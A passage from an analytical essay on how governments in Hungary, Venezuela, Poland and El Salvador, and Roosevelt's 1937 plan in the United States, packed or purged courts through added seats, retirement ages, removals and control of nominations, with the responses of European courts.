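| Late 2010 | An earlier judge leaves to become an ambassador | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| September 2011 | Judges take up his seat and the four new ones | 7 | 8 | 1 |
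| Spring 2013 | An earlier judge's term ends and parliament replaces him | 8 | 7 | −1 |

Judges chosen under the new rules formed a majority from the spring of 2013, about three years after the election. The figures fit the seat inequality. In late 2010, the other judges outnumbered them by 6. Adding five judges reduced that lead to 1, and replacing one judge shifted the balance by 2, which gave the judges chosen under the new rules a majority of 1.

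Counting every earlier judge as an opponent overstates the opposition on the court, because the old committee rule had produced some judges acceptable to Fidesz. But the government's choices included István Stumpf, elected in 2010, who had been a minister in Orbán's first government, and István Balsai, elected in 2011, who was a sitting Fidesz member of parliament.

The extra seats gave the government control of the court more than a year earlier, and before the 2014 election. Without them, the same vacancies would have given it four judges out of 11 in the spring of 2013. The terms of three more of the earlier judges ended in 2014, so a government with two-thirds of parliament would probably have had a majority on the court by the end of that year anyway. Fidesz won two-thirds again in the 2014 election, but in 2011 it could not have known that it would.

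The Hungarian government also depended less on who sat on the court than Chávez had, because it could amend the constitution whenever it lost. When the court struck down a retroactive tax of up to 98% on certain payments to public officials, the government reintroduced the tax the same day, together with the amendment that cut the court's jurisdiction over fiscal matters. Until 2013 the court kept annulling laws, including one that criminalised homelessness, one that took official status from more than 300 churches, and one that made judges retire early. In March 2013 parliament passed the Fourth Amendment, which Sobreira describes as reinstating several measures the court had struck down. The amendment also annulled the court's precedents from before the new constitution took effect in 2012. Within weeks, judges chosen by the government held a majority on the court, and the government had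 less need to override it.

The new terms are harder to judge. Replacing a renewable nine-year term with a single 12-year term weakens the dependence effect, and a new democracy might well choose a single term for that reason. But the longer term also prolongs the selection effect. The five judges who joined in September 2011 could expect to serve until 2023, during the third parliament after the one that elected them.

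### Roosevelt's plan of 1937

Roosevelt won re-election by a landslide in 1936 after the Supreme Court had struck down several of his economic laws. In February 1937 he asked Congress to let him appoint one extra justice for each sitting justice who was over 70 and had not retired, up to six. Six of the nine justices were over 70, so he could have expanded the court to 15 immediately.

Four justices regularly voted against Roosevelt's programme, three usually supported it and two moved between the sides. If the two are counted as opponents, he needed four new seats for a majority of seven to six. Six new seats would have given him a majority of nine to six. He also faced no special legal obstacle. Human Rights Watch, comparing Venezuela with the United States in 2004, acknowledged that US law does not explicitly prohibit packing the Court.

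Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court gradually lost support. He first argued that elderly justices could not keep up with their work. In March Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered in a letter to a senator that the Court was up to date, and that more justices would slow it down because there would be more people to consult and persuade. The Court then upheld a state minimum-wage law and, in April, the national law on trade unions, with Justice Owen Roberts in the majority both times. In May Willis Van Devanter, one of the four justices who regularly opposed Roosevelt's laws, announced his retirement. Roosevelt was now winning cases and had a seat to fill, so legislators who had reluctantly supported the plan had less reason to continue.

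In June the Senate Judiciary Committee, on which Roosevelt's party had a majority, recommended rejecting the bill. *Court-Packing in Venezuela* (Mariner, 2004) quotes the committee, which called the plan "a needless, futile and utterly dangerous abandonment of constitutional principle". The majority leader, Joseph Robinson, who had been collecting votes for a compromise, died in July, and the Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20.

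Roosevelt's failed bill could not have influenced Roberts's vote in the minimum-wage case, because the justices voted in private in December 1936, before Roosevelt announced the plan. The election may have influenced him. Kosař and Šipulová cite his change of position as a typical example of political pressure on a court, but this vote is doubtful evidence that the threat of adding seats worked.

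Roosevelt's court-packing plan failed despite his large majority, while Chávez succeeded with a slim one. The more important difference seems to be how much legislators depended on the executive. American senators owed their seats to the voters of their states, and when Roosevelt campaigned against several of his Democratic opponents in the 1938 primaries, nearly all of them won. Orbán led his party and had a large say in who could run as its candidates. Madison's argument that each department needs a will of its own therefore applies to the legislature as much as to the court, because a legislature that follows the executive will create and fill whatever seats the executive asks for.

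### Caseload and mandate

Kosař and Šipulová list five justifications that governments give for changing a court's membership: easing a transition to democracy, removing corrupt judges, responding to earlier court-packing, rebalancing an unrepresentative court, and making the court more efficient. They accept that each can be a good reason, but argue that some ways of acting on it are still unjustified.

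The official reason for adding seats in Venezuela was caseload. Human Rights Watch interviewed four sitting justices and one former justice, who said only two or three of the six chambers had trouble keeping up. If it was two, eight of the 12 new seats went to chambers without a backlog. Iván Rincón, the tribunal's president and supposedly an ally of Chávez, could justify the other chambers' new seats only as help with administrative work. Five interviews are a small sample, and sitting justices have an interest in not sharing their power. But the law's design also casts doubt on the official reason. It created no new chambers, so the tribunal had more justices to write rulings but no more panels to decide cases. Varela had also said openly that the law would get the ten justices off the tribunal.

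Human Rights Watch attributed the workload argument to, among others, Calixto Ortega, a legislator who later became a justice of the constitutional chamber.

Hungary's caseload argument was somewhat better. From January 2012, the new constitution let people challenge ordinary court judgments before the Constitutional Court, which was likely to bring in many cases. However, the same reform ended the right of any citizen to challenge any law, which had been a large source of petitions. The four additional judges also took office months before the new complaints began.

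Governments also appeal to their democratic mandate. This argument has some force, because judges chosen by earlier parliaments can block a programme that voters have just endorsed. But a mandate won in one election better supports filling vacancies as they arise, which Fidesz could have done, than adding seats with 12-year terms. Kosař and Šipulová suggest conditions for rebalancing a court, such as support from several parties or review by several bodies. Neither government sought opposition votes for its enlargement, and Hungary's two-thirds majority in parliament had the support of little more than half of the voters.

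Chávez's supporters also argued that opposition justices were bending the law for political ends. Human Rights Watch accepted that some of them might be, but said the remedy should have made the tribunal less political. When its researchers raised the danger of the new powers in May 2004, the tribunal's president, the attorney general and a government legislator all assured them that those in charge would show restraint. Human Rights Watch replied that these assurances were irrelevant because the rule of law cannot depend on the self-restraint of people in power.

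## Removing judges before their terms end

Most constitutions forbid a government to dismiss a judge because it dislikes her rulings. A government that wants judges gone therefore tends to remove them through a rule about something else, such as their age or the name of their court. Because the rule applies to everyone it covers, a judge cannot easily prove that she was the target.

### Hungary's retirement age

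From 1869 Hungarian judges could serve until age 70. A new constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect on 1 January 2012 and lowered the limit to the general retirement age, then 62. Judges who had already reached 62 had to leave by 30 June, and those who reached it during 2012 had to leave by the end of December. *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges* (Halmai, 2017) reports that the rule was added to the text in April 2011, immediately before the final vote and without consultation.

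The change affected about 274 judges, a tenth of the Hungarian judiciary. The European Commission later used the same figure for judges and prosecutors together, so the number of judges may be somewhat lower. The change affected the top of the judiciary most, because judges usually become court presidents late in their careers. Halmai counts 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges, six of the 20 county court presidents and four of the five appeal court presidents among those affected. Kosař and Šipulová call this kind of reform "a seemingly neutral scheme".

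The government had also arranged who would choose the successors. In June 2011 parliament suspended all judicial appointments until the new constitution took effect, so András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, could no longer appoint court leaders. The power then passed to the head of a new National Judicial Office, whom parliament elects by a two-thirds vote. The head could fill each vacancy with any of the three candidates ranked highest by the judges of the court concerned, or reject them all. The first head, Tünde Handó, was married to a Fidesz politician who had helped draft the constitution.

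On 16 July 2012 the Hungarian Constitutional Court (2012) annulled the new age limit retroactively from 1 January. The majority objected that the law gave judges no transitional period and left the limit to an ordinary pension law. Halmai names seven dissenting judges, including Stumpf and Balsai, so on a court of 15 one more dissent would have saved the law. Stumpf argued that the judges no longer had a case because they had already lost their posts. The first group had left 16 days before the ruling, and Hungary's president had signed the second group's dismissals ten days before it.

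The ruling struck down the law but did not reinstate any judges. Orbán said the new system would stay. The president said he had no power to withdraw his decisions, and the head of the National Judicial Office told the judges to sue in the labour courts. She added that even those who won would not displace the people hired or promoted in the meantime.

The European Commission, which enforces EU law, had also sued Hungary, and it won in the Court of Justice of the European Union (*Commission v Hungary*, 2012). The government said it wanted a uniform retirement age across the public sector and more openings for young lawyers. The court accepted both aims as legitimate but found that the law went further than the first required and did not achieve the second. The law lowered the judges' retirement age by eight years at once, while the general retirement age was due to rise by three years over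 an eight-year period. Eight age groups would leave the courts in 2012 and only one in 2013, so openings for young lawyers would soon become scarce. The court treated the case as age discrimination and did not address judicial independence, which Halmai calls a missed opportunity.

In March 2013 parliament replaced the rule with a gradual reduction to 65 by 2023. It let the dismissed judges choose between reinstatement with back pay, a year's salary and a reserve post. But those who had led a court or one of its divisions could have that position back only if it was still vacant. Hungary had told the EU court that recruiting new judges would have no effect on any later reinstatement. Judges who took their case to Strasbourg claimed that only two leading positions were still vacant in the whole country, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *J.B. and Others v. Hungary* (2014). (The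 Strasbourg court hears complaints against the members of the Council of Europe, a separate and larger body than the EU.)

Halmai reports that 164 judges sued and all won. Only 56 asked to return, and most did not recover their leading posts. In the European Court of Human Rights' *J.B. and Others v. Hungary* (2018), 52 of the applicants had taken the year's salary and 28 had chosen reinstatement. The court rejected the complaints of the 52 because it considered the money adequate redress. One former head of division said he had taken the payment only because someone else now held his position. When he sued for the rest of his lost earnings, the Hungarian courts held that his own choice had caused the loss.

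### András Baka and the renamed court

Baka was 59 when the age limit took effect, so it could not remove him. Parliament had elected him in 2009 for a six-year term, after 17 years as a judge in Strasbourg. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Baka v. Hungary*, he and other court presidents warned Hungary's leaders in an April 2011 letter that the new limit would end the careers of a tenth of the country's judges, and the limit was one of four subjects on which he criticised the government's plans.

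Hungary's Fundamental Law gave the Supreme Court its historical name, the Kúria. A transitional provision ended the term of the court's president, András Baka, on the day the change took effect, three and a half years early. Halmai finds that the court's structure and powers had barely changed. A new law also required the president of the Kúria to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary. Baka's years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg did not count, so he could not stand for his old job. He stayed at the court as head of one of its panels, and parliament elected Péter Darák president.

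Baka could not challenge his removal in Hungary because the provision that ended his term had constitutional status. His deputy, Lajos Erményi, was able to bring a complaint because his term had been ended by an ordinary statute. The Constitutional Court rejected it in March 2013 by eight votes to seven, holding that the reorganisation of the courts justified ending his term. Erményi then applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in November 2016, almost two years after his death.

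Baka won at the Strasbourg court in 2014 and again in June 2016, before its most senior panel, the Grand Chamber. The Grand Chamber found that Hungary had denied him access to a court and violated his freedom of expression, and awarded him €70,000 in damages. It had no power to reinstate him, and his term would have ended a year before the judgment anyway. Halmai adds that telling Hungary to repeal the provision would not have helped either, because it was written for one occasion and had already been used.

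The Grand Chamber also thought that Baka's removal would discourage other judges from taking part in public debate about the courts, which seems right. In the model d > p × V, a court president who saw this happen had reason to raise her estimate of p, the chance of losing her post, even though nobody had threatened her.

### Poland's Supreme Court

Poland's government used the same method in 2018, but added a power to make exceptions. A law in force from 3 April lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. By the European Commission's count, it affected 27 of the 72 serving judges, including the court's First President, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose constitutional term ran until April 2020.

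A judge who wanted to stay past 65 had to ask the president of Poland, who could grant three more years and then another three. The law set no criteria for his decision, he did not have to give reasons, and nobody could appeal. He could keep the judges he liked, so each judge approaching 65 had a reason to avoid annoying him. The government replied that judges vote in secret, so the president could not know whom to reward. Secret voting does make judges less dependent on the president, but a president can still learn a good deal from published dissents and judges' public statements.

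In *Commission v Poland* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the official explanation, again that judges should retire at the same age as everyone else. Other Polish workers could retire at that age but didn't have to. The law also cut the judges' retirement age by five years while letting the president extend a judge's service by six, which fitted badly with the stated aim. The court noted that the government's own explanatory memorandum raised serious doubts about the law's aims. It went further than it had in the Hungarian case and held that the law undermined the principle that judges cannot be removed.

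Poland's better argument was that 17 of the 27 judges had joined the court between 1990 and 2002, when the retirement age was 65, so the new law gave them the term they had originally expected. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that their careers would still end earlier than the law had provided before the reform. Poland may have had a point about fairness to those 17 judges, but its argument does not address the effect on the court, which would have lost the same number of members at once whatever they had expected when they joined.

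Poland also pointed out that the EU court's own judges serve six-year terms and depend on governments for renewal. The court replied that all member states must agree to a reappointment. This reply isn't entirely convincing, since a judge is unlikely to stay if his government doesn't renominate him.

The timing of the case mattered more than the reasoning. The Commission sued on 2 October 2018 and requested an immediate order. On 19 October, about three and a half months after the first judges had to leave, the court's vice-president ordered Poland to suspend the law, let the judges return to their posts and appoint nobody in their place. In November, Poland passed a law that, under its text, kept or reinstated all of them and treated their service as uninterrupted. When the final judgment came in June 2019, they had been back for months, and Gersdorf completed her term. The same court later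 ruled against the lower retirement ages in Poland's ordinary courts, in a judgment discussed by the legal scholar Kirst.

Reinstatement did not restore the Supreme Court to its earlier membership. The president had enlarged the court and appointed new judges shortly before the October order, and the new judges kept their seats when the others returned.

### Venezuela's provisional judges

A government can remove judges who lack tenure without passing a retirement law. Venezuela's 1999 constitution requires public competitions for judicial posts, but most lower-court judges were still provisional, so a commission of the Supreme Tribunal could dismiss them without a hearing.

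In August 2003 an administrative court in Caracas ruled against a government health programme that employed Cuban doctors without Venezuelan licences. In October a disciplinary body dismissed three of the court's five judges, all of them provisional, for a legal error in an earlier decision. The other two had also taken part in that decision but retired without punishment. One of them, Luisa Estella Morales, joined the Supreme Tribunal the following year and later became its president.

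The three judges took their case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies a regional human rights treaty. In *Apitz Barbera v. Venezuela* (2008), the court ordered the government to return them to equivalent posts, or to compensate them if that was impossible. Four months later the Supreme Tribunal's constitutional chamber declared the judgment unenforceable and asked the government to leave the treaty, which it eventually did. The Assembly's 2004 enlargement of the tribunal therefore helped block the remedy for judges dismissed in 2003.

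*Reverón Trujillo v. Venezuela* (2009) concerned a provisional judge whose dismissal Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal had found unlawful. The Tribunal still refused to reinstate her because her post was provisional. The Inter-American Court held that provisional judges must be protected from dismissal at will until a competition fills the post or another condition fixed in advance is met. This is the right rule, because otherwise a state could abolish judicial tenure by never holding the competitions.

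In December 2009 Venezuelan judges began to risk prison as well as their jobs. Judge María Lourdes Afiuni released Eligio Cedeño, a banker who had been in custody awaiting trial for almost three years. The legal limit was two, and a United Nations working group had found his detention arbitrary. Police arrested Afiuni the same day. The next day President Chávez called her a bandit on television and demanded that she get 30 years in prison. She spent more than a year in a women's prison and more than two years under house arrest. In 2019 a court sentenced her to five years for "spiritual corruption", although prosecutors had never shown that she took any money.

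In the model, the arrest raised V, because a judge who ruled against the government could now lose her liberty as well as her post. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that other judges feared the same fate. Its evidence came from interviews, and nobody can count the prisoners whom judges were too afraid to release. But the warning would have been hard to miss, since the president had delivered it on national television.

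### El Salvador on 1 May 2021

El Salvador's constitution lets the legislature remove a Supreme Court justice by a two-thirds vote, for causes already set by law. President Nayib Bukele's party won exactly two-thirds of the seats, 56 of 84, in the 2021 election. On the evening of the new legislature's first session, 64 deputies voted to remove all five justices of the constitutional chamber without giving them a hearing. The deputies accused the chamber of obstructing the government's handling of the pandemic, which meant that they objected to its rulings.

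The chamber ruled that same evening that the vote was unconstitutional. The legislature ignored the ruling and swore in five replacements without choosing them from the candidate lists that the constitution requires. Police escorted the new judges to the court building. The deputies also replaced the attorney general, Raúl Melara, whose office had been investigating officials over pandemic spending. In one night, the legislature had removed judges with the power to annul the government's acts and a prosecutor whose investigations could expose them. None of the six officials got their posts back.

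At the end of August the legislature passed a law requiring judges to retire at 60 or after 30 years of service, which affected about a third of the country's judges. The Supreme Court, by then friendly to Bukele, could keep those it wanted, much as Poland's president could have. Three days later the new constitutional chamber ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row. An earlier chamber had held in 2014 that a former president had to wait ten years, and the text of the constitution had not changed since. Bukele ran again in 2024 and won about 85% of the vote.

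### Why compensation does not restore the check

Courts usually hear disputes over a judge's removal as individual complaints, so they ask how to compensate the judge. A year's salary may do that quite well, but it does nothing for the people whose cases will now come before the judge's successor. The cost to a government is also modest. The lowest payment to any of the Hungarian applicants in Strasbourg was about €25,000, and paying twice that to each of 274 people would have cost under €14 million.

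A quick ruling is not enough to protect judges either. El Salvador's justices ruled within hours, and the Hungarian Constitutional Court ruled 16 days after the first judges left, but in both cases it was left to the government's allies to decide whether anyone returned. The Polish order differed because it came from a court whose members the government could not replace, and because it prohibited new appointments to the disputed seats. The EU court also handled the Hungarian case quickly, but Hungary could still fill the posts while the case was pending.

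The argument against reinstating the removed judges is that their successors also have tenure and may have done nothing wrong, so dismissing them would repeat the original injustice. According to Halmai, the European Parliament nevertheless asked Hungary in July 2013 to reinstate presiding judges even where someone else had since taken the post. A government could instead make every appointment to a disputed seat conditional until the courts have ruled. But if the government could influence the outcome, the new judge would have the same reason as Venezuela's provisional judges to avoid displeasing it.

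## Blocking appointments and controlling nominations: Poland, 2015 to 2023

The conservative party Law and Justice won Poland's October 2015 election with 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Changing the constitution takes a two-thirds majority, so the party could not rewrite the constitutional rules for judges as Fidesz had in Hungary. But it could pass ordinary laws, and its ally Andrzej Duda, elected as its candidate, had become president that August. The party used its majority and Duda's support to take control of the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that can annul laws, and then of the nomination of other judges.

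The Tribunal has 15 judges, whom the Sejm elects by an absolute majority for single nine-year terms. Rishan cites the legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski's view that the Tribunal helped protect human rights between 1997 and 2015. The government could fill vacancies without opposition votes, but it would have had to wait for enough seats to open. It moved faster by using the steps before and after a judge's election. The table shows who controls each step.

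| Step | Constitutional Tribunal | Other courts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominate | 50 deputies, or the Sejm's presidium | National Council of the Judiciary |
| Elect or appoint | The Sejm | The president |
| Swear in | The president | The president |
| Assign cases | The Tribunal's president | Court presidents, and from 2018 partly a computerised draw |
| Publish rulings | The prime minister | No publication needed |

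### Ten elections for five seats

Five judges' terms were due to end in late 2015. The governing party, Civic Platform, had lost the presidency in May and expected to lose the Sejm too. The European Court of Human Rights describes what followed in *Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021). In June the old Sejm passed a law whose transitional rule let it fill all five seats, although only three would become vacant before its term ended on 11 November. The other two would become vacant on 2 and 8 December. On 8 October, at its last session, the Sejm elected five judges.

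Duda did not swear in any of the five judges the old Sejm had elected. On 25 November the new Sejm declared that their elections had no legal effect, but cited no legal basis for this. On 2 December it elected five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of them that night, hours before the Tribunal was due to rule on the old Sejm's law, and the fifth a week later. When the four arrived for work on the morning of 3 December, the Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, refused to let them hear cases.

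The Tribunal ruled later that day, 3 December, that a seat belongs to the Sejm in whose term it falls vacant. The old Sejm had therefore validly elected three judges, and Duda had to swear them in at once. But the old Sejm had no right to fill the two seats falling vacant in December. The Tribunal reasoned that if the old Sejm could fill those in advance, it could also have filled seats due to fall vacant years later.

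Law and Justice deputies wrote the original challenge to the old Sejm's law but withdrew it after winning the election. Civic Platform deputies then filed the same challenge, although their own party had passed the law. Presumably they hoped to save three of the five judges by giving up the other two.

In January 2016 Rzepliński admitted the two new judges who had taken the December seats. That left three seats with two claimants each: a judge whom the old Sejm had elected but Duda would not swear in, and a judge whom Duda had sworn in but Rzepliński would not give cases.

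### The arguments over the three seats

*The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, by Kida and Romanowski, defends the new Sejm's election of judges. Romanowski was a deputy justice minister in the Law and Justice government and the tone is openly partisan, but the legal points need an answer. Kida and Romanowski argue that one Sejm's unfinished business lapses when the next one meets, and that the October elections were unfinished because none of the judges elected had taken the oath. They add that the Tribunal can review laws but not individual decisions such as an election, as it conceded in January 2016 when it declined to review the Sejm's resolutions. Finally, they argue that the Tribunal's rulings take effect only on publication, and that the new judges were already in office by then.

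The Polish government made similar arguments in Strasbourg. It said the oath was the final check on a judge's election and that Polish law offered no way to contest the judge's status afterwards.

The argument about unfinished business works only if the oath is part of choosing a judge. The Tribunal held that a judge acquires the office when the Sejm votes, and that the president must receive the judge's oath and has no discretion to refuse it. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a president could hand the choice to the next Sejm by waiting, which would give him a veto that the constitution does not mention.

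The point about individual decisions is stronger, because the Tribunal never annulled the election of the three new judges by name. But it held that their seats already had lawful holders, and a parliament cannot fill a seat that is not vacant. The European Court of Human Rights also noted an inconsistency in the government's case. The government argued that Polish law had no procedure for challenging an election by the Sejm, but it had not explained what allowed the new Sejm and the president to undo the October elections of judges.

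Kida and Romanowski are right that Civic Platform started the dispute. Majorities led by Civic Platform had elected nine of the ten judges whose terms were not ending, and would have chosen 14 of the 15 if all five judges elected in October had taken office. That justified the next Sejm in electing two new judges, but it elected five.

### Quorum, gazette and presidency

On 22 December 2015 the Sejm passed a law requiring the Tribunal to decide most cases with a full bench of at least 13 judges and by a two-thirds majority, and to hear applications in the order in which they arrived. Rzepliński had 12 judges after he admitted the two in January. He could reach 13 only by admitting at least one of the three whose seats were in dispute.

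The two-thirds rule required ten votes on a bench of 15, and ten judges remained from before the election. If Rzepliński had admitted all three disputed judges, the earlier judges could have annulled a law only by voting unanimously. They would have lost even that power in April 2016, when the term of one of them ended.

In March 2016 the Tribunal, with 12 judges sitting, struck down the law that set its new procedure, and it refused to follow that procedure in deciding the case. The government replied that the Tribunal had broken the law in force and that the result was not a valid ruling. The objection has some force, since a court that chooses which procedural rules to obey has escaped a check on itself. But on the government's view, a parliament could pass a statute that stopped a court from working, and the court could never review it.

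Prime Minister Beata Szydło refused to publish the ruling in the official gazette. The constitution requires immediate publication, and rulings take effect when published. In July the Sejm passed another law, which ordered the Tribunal's president to assign cases to every judge who had taken the oath. The Tribunal struck down that provision in August, and Szydło withheld that ruling as well. The government published both in June 2018, with a note that the Tribunal had issued them unlawfully. By then the laws they concerned were no longer in force. Kida and Romanowski complain that Donald Tusk's government, in office since December 2023, also refuses to publish the Tribunal's rulings, though Tusk's government gives the irregular appointments as its reason.

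Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. A law passed six days earlier had created the post of acting president of the Tribunal, and on 20 December Duda gave it to Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges the new Sejm had elected. The same day, she admitted the three disputed judges and convened the meeting at which the judges propose candidates for the permanent post. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), one of the 15 judges was absent, eight of the 14 present refused to vote until he could attend, and the remaining six went ahead, although the constitution requires candidates to have the support of a majority. Duda then appointed Przyłębska.

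| Date | What changed | Judges hearing cases, chosen since November 2015 | Judges hearing cases, chosen earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2015 | Five seats have no admitted judge | 0 | 10 |
| January 2016 | Rzepliński admits two judges | 2 | 10 |
| April 2016 | An earlier judge's term ends | 3 | 9 |
| 20 December 2016 | Rzepliński has left; his successor and the three disputed judges join | 7 | 8 |
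| Early 2017 | An earlier judge returns to the Supreme Court | 8 | 7 |

Without the three disputed seats, the same departures would have given the new Sejm's judges a majority only in December 2019. Law and Justice was still in power then, so the disputed seats brought the majority forward by almost three years, during which the party passed most of its laws on the other courts. The table also understates the importance of Duda's appointment of Przyłębska as president of the Tribunal. The president chooses the panels, in principle by alphabetical order but taking account of the type of case and the number pending, and so could decide who heard cases before the government had a majority of the judges.

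In October 2017 a panel of five, including two of the three disputed judges, ruled by four votes to one that Przyłębska had been right to admit all three. Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, an independent ombudsman, asked for the disputed judges to stand aside in 16 cases, but judges whose own position was at issue helped decide his requests, so he withdrew several applications. A court can stop being a useful check in this way without ruling against anyone, because people stop bringing cases.

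### The National Council of the Judiciary

The president appoints Polish judges outside the Constitutional Tribunal, but only on the proposal of the National Council of the Judiciary. The council nominates a candidate for each vacancy, whether a first post or a promotion. Nobody can be appointed without its nomination, which is the power Hamilton described in the American president.

The National Council of the Judiciary has 25 members. Ten are six members of parliament, the justice minister, a representative of the president, and the heads of the Supreme Court and the Supreme Administrative Court. The other 15 must be judges. The constitution does not say who chooses them, and until 2018 other judges did. A law of December 2017 gave the choice to the Sejm and ended the sitting judges' four-year terms early. Politicians and people they had chosen then held 23 of the 25 seats, up from eight.

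The law required a three-fifths majority to elect the members but allowed an absolute majority to elect them if the first vote failed. This fallback resembles the fourth-vote rule in Venezuela's 2004 law and removes most of the reason to negotiate with an opposition. The government did not need it in March 2018 because most of the opposition boycotted the vote.

The government argued that the constitution's silence left the question to parliament, that judges should not choose their own overseers, and that Spain's parliament also elects the judges on its council. The comparison with Spain is only partly fair, because Spain has no fallback and its parties have to agree. When they could not, the old council stayed in office for more than five years after its term ended. Poland's rule avoids that deadlock by letting the majority decide.

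In 2007 the Constitutional Tribunal took the view that judges choose the 15 judicial members of the National Council of the Judiciary. In June 2017, a few months after judges chosen by the new Sejm became a majority on the Tribunal, it held that the existing system for choosing those members was unconstitutional. This ruling gave the government a legal basis for taking over the Council.

Estimates of the number of judges appointed through the new council usually run from 2,500 to 3,000, out of about 10,000 in the country. Many of them were sitting judges who moved to a higher court, so the figure overstates how many new people entered the judiciary. But promotions matter too, because a council that politicians control can make existing judges depend on it for advancement, as well as select new judges for their views.

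The government concentrated on particular chambers of the Supreme Court. A law passed on the same day as the one on the council created a Disciplinary Chamber, which tried judges, and a Chamber of Extraordinary Control and Public Affairs, which rules on the validity of elections and can reopen final judgments. The new council nominated all the first members of both chambers. The government could therefore influence elections and judicial discipline without a majority in the Supreme Court as a whole, where its attempt to lower the retirement age had failed in 2018.

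### Discipline

The justice minister chose the officials who bring disciplinary charges against judges. For six months, until February 2018, he could also dismiss the presidents of the ordinary courts without giving reasons, and he replaced roughly 150 presidents and vice-presidents.

The case of Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in the northern city of Olsztyn, shows how discipline protected the new appointments. In November 2019 he was hearing an appeal from a judgment by a judge whom the new council had nominated. Candidates for the council needed signatures from 25 judges or 2,000 citizens, and the Sejm's administration was keeping the signature lists secret. Juszczyszyn ordered it to produce them. The minister ended his temporary posting to a higher court, and the president of his own court, who was a member of the new council, suspended him. In February 2020 the Disciplinary Chamber suspended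 him indefinitely and cut his pay by 40%. He returned to work in May 2022.

A law of December 2019 made it a disciplinary offence for a judge to question the validity of another judge's appointment or the legitimacy of a constitutional body. In the model d > p × V, this gave one kind of ruling a high p. A judge could still decide against the state in a tax case with little risk, but she took a large risk if she questioned whether a colleague's appointment was lawful, and the rest of the system depended on that question.

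The EU court ordered Poland in April 2020 to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber's work on cases against judges. Poland did not fully comply, and from November 2021 it owed a fine of €1 million a day, which the court halved in April 2023. The fine stopped in June 2023, after reaching a total of about €550 million. Under this pressure, parliament abolished the chamber in 2022, but it did not undo the appointments, and the chamber's judges could move to other parts of the Supreme Court.

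### What the European courts held

After boar and deer damaged its fields, Xero Flor, the turf-growing company in the Strasbourg case, complained to the Constitutional Tribunal that the rules on compensation were unconstitutional. In July 2017 a panel of five ended the case by three votes to two. One of the three disputed judges, identified as M.M. in the Strasbourg judgment, was on the panel and was responsible for preparing the case.

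The European Court of Human Rights applied a test from an earlier Icelandic case. It asks whether the authorities clearly broke domestic law, whether the rule they broke was a fundamental rather than technical part of the appointment procedure, and whether national courts effectively reviewed the breach. The court relied on the Polish Tribunal's own rulings of 2015 and 2016 for the first two points, and on the third the government itself had said that no review existed. The court gave little or no weight to the October 2017 ruling because two of the judges who made it were deciding on their own status. It concluded that the company had not had a "tribunal established by law" and awarded it €3,418 in costs. It refused compensation for the turf because it could not know how a lawful panel would have decided.

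Szwed, in *Polish Constitutional Tribunal Crisis from the Perspective of the European Convention*, considers the ruling fundamental, partly because it clarified when the right to a fair trial covers constitutional courts. The Polish justice minister, who was also the prosecutor general, asked the Tribunal to review that right, and in November 2021 the Tribunal held that the right could not apply to the Tribunal itself.

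The European Court of Human Rights then ruled on judges nominated by the new council. In July 2021 it held that the Disciplinary Chamber was not a tribunal established by law, because the council that had nominated its members was not independent of parliament and government. It reached the same result for the Chamber of Extraordinary Control that November and for part of the civil chamber in February 2022. In November 2023 it ruled for Lech Wałęsa, the former president, who had won a defamation case years earlier. The Chamber of Extraordinary Control had overturned that final judgment at the prosecutor general's request. The court called the problem systemic, told Poland to fix it and suspended similar cases. About 1,600 of them have since resumed, according to Antena 3's *Ne confruntăm cu Armaghedonul*, a Romanian report that relays Politico. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, expects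 compensation to exceed €12 million, or about €7,500 a case. The total will grow as long as the judges concerned keep deciding cases.

In 2021 the EU court held that Polish courts must be able to review whether a judge was lawfully appointed. One of those rulings, on 6 October, concerned Żurek, then a judge whose superiors had transferred him against his will. The next day the Constitutional Tribunal declared that the EU treaties, as the EU court interprets them, are incompatible with the Polish constitution on this point. It had taken a similar position in July on the EU court's interim orders. The Tribunal, which had once checked the government, was now protecting the government's other appointments from review.

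The European Commission sued Poland over these two judgments, and a new Polish government accepted its complaints before the ruling. On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the Commission on every point. It found that the election of the three judges in December 2015 and the appointment of the Tribunal's president a year later had seriously breached the rules, and concluded that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. The case came before the Grand Chamber, which the court reserves for important cases (Wahl 2026, *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*). It was the fifth infringement ruling against Poland over judicial independence and the rule of law, according to Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around*.

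Critics attacked the judgment from opposite directions. A former Law and Justice prime minister called it a "usurpation" of power (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court*, 2025), and Kida and Romanowski argue that the treaties give the EU court no authority over how a member state fills its constitutional court. That objection has some weight, because the treaties do leave the organisation of courts to the member states. The EU court answers that states must still organise them so that people get effective judicial protection. Jaraczewski and Pech (2026), in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, ask instead whether the EU court made a category error by treating such a body's output as rulings at all.

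When a court is irregular, someone has to decide whether its decisions are valid. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *„R” S.A. v AW „T” sp. z o.o* (2025) arose when the Chamber of Extraordinary Control sent a closed case back to a lower court. The EU court held that the lower court must be able to check whether the chamber was a lawful tribunal and, where protecting EU law requires it, treat the chamber's decision as void. This gives the power of review to judges whom the government had not replaced, but it also means that two courts in the same country may disagree about whether a judgment legally exists.

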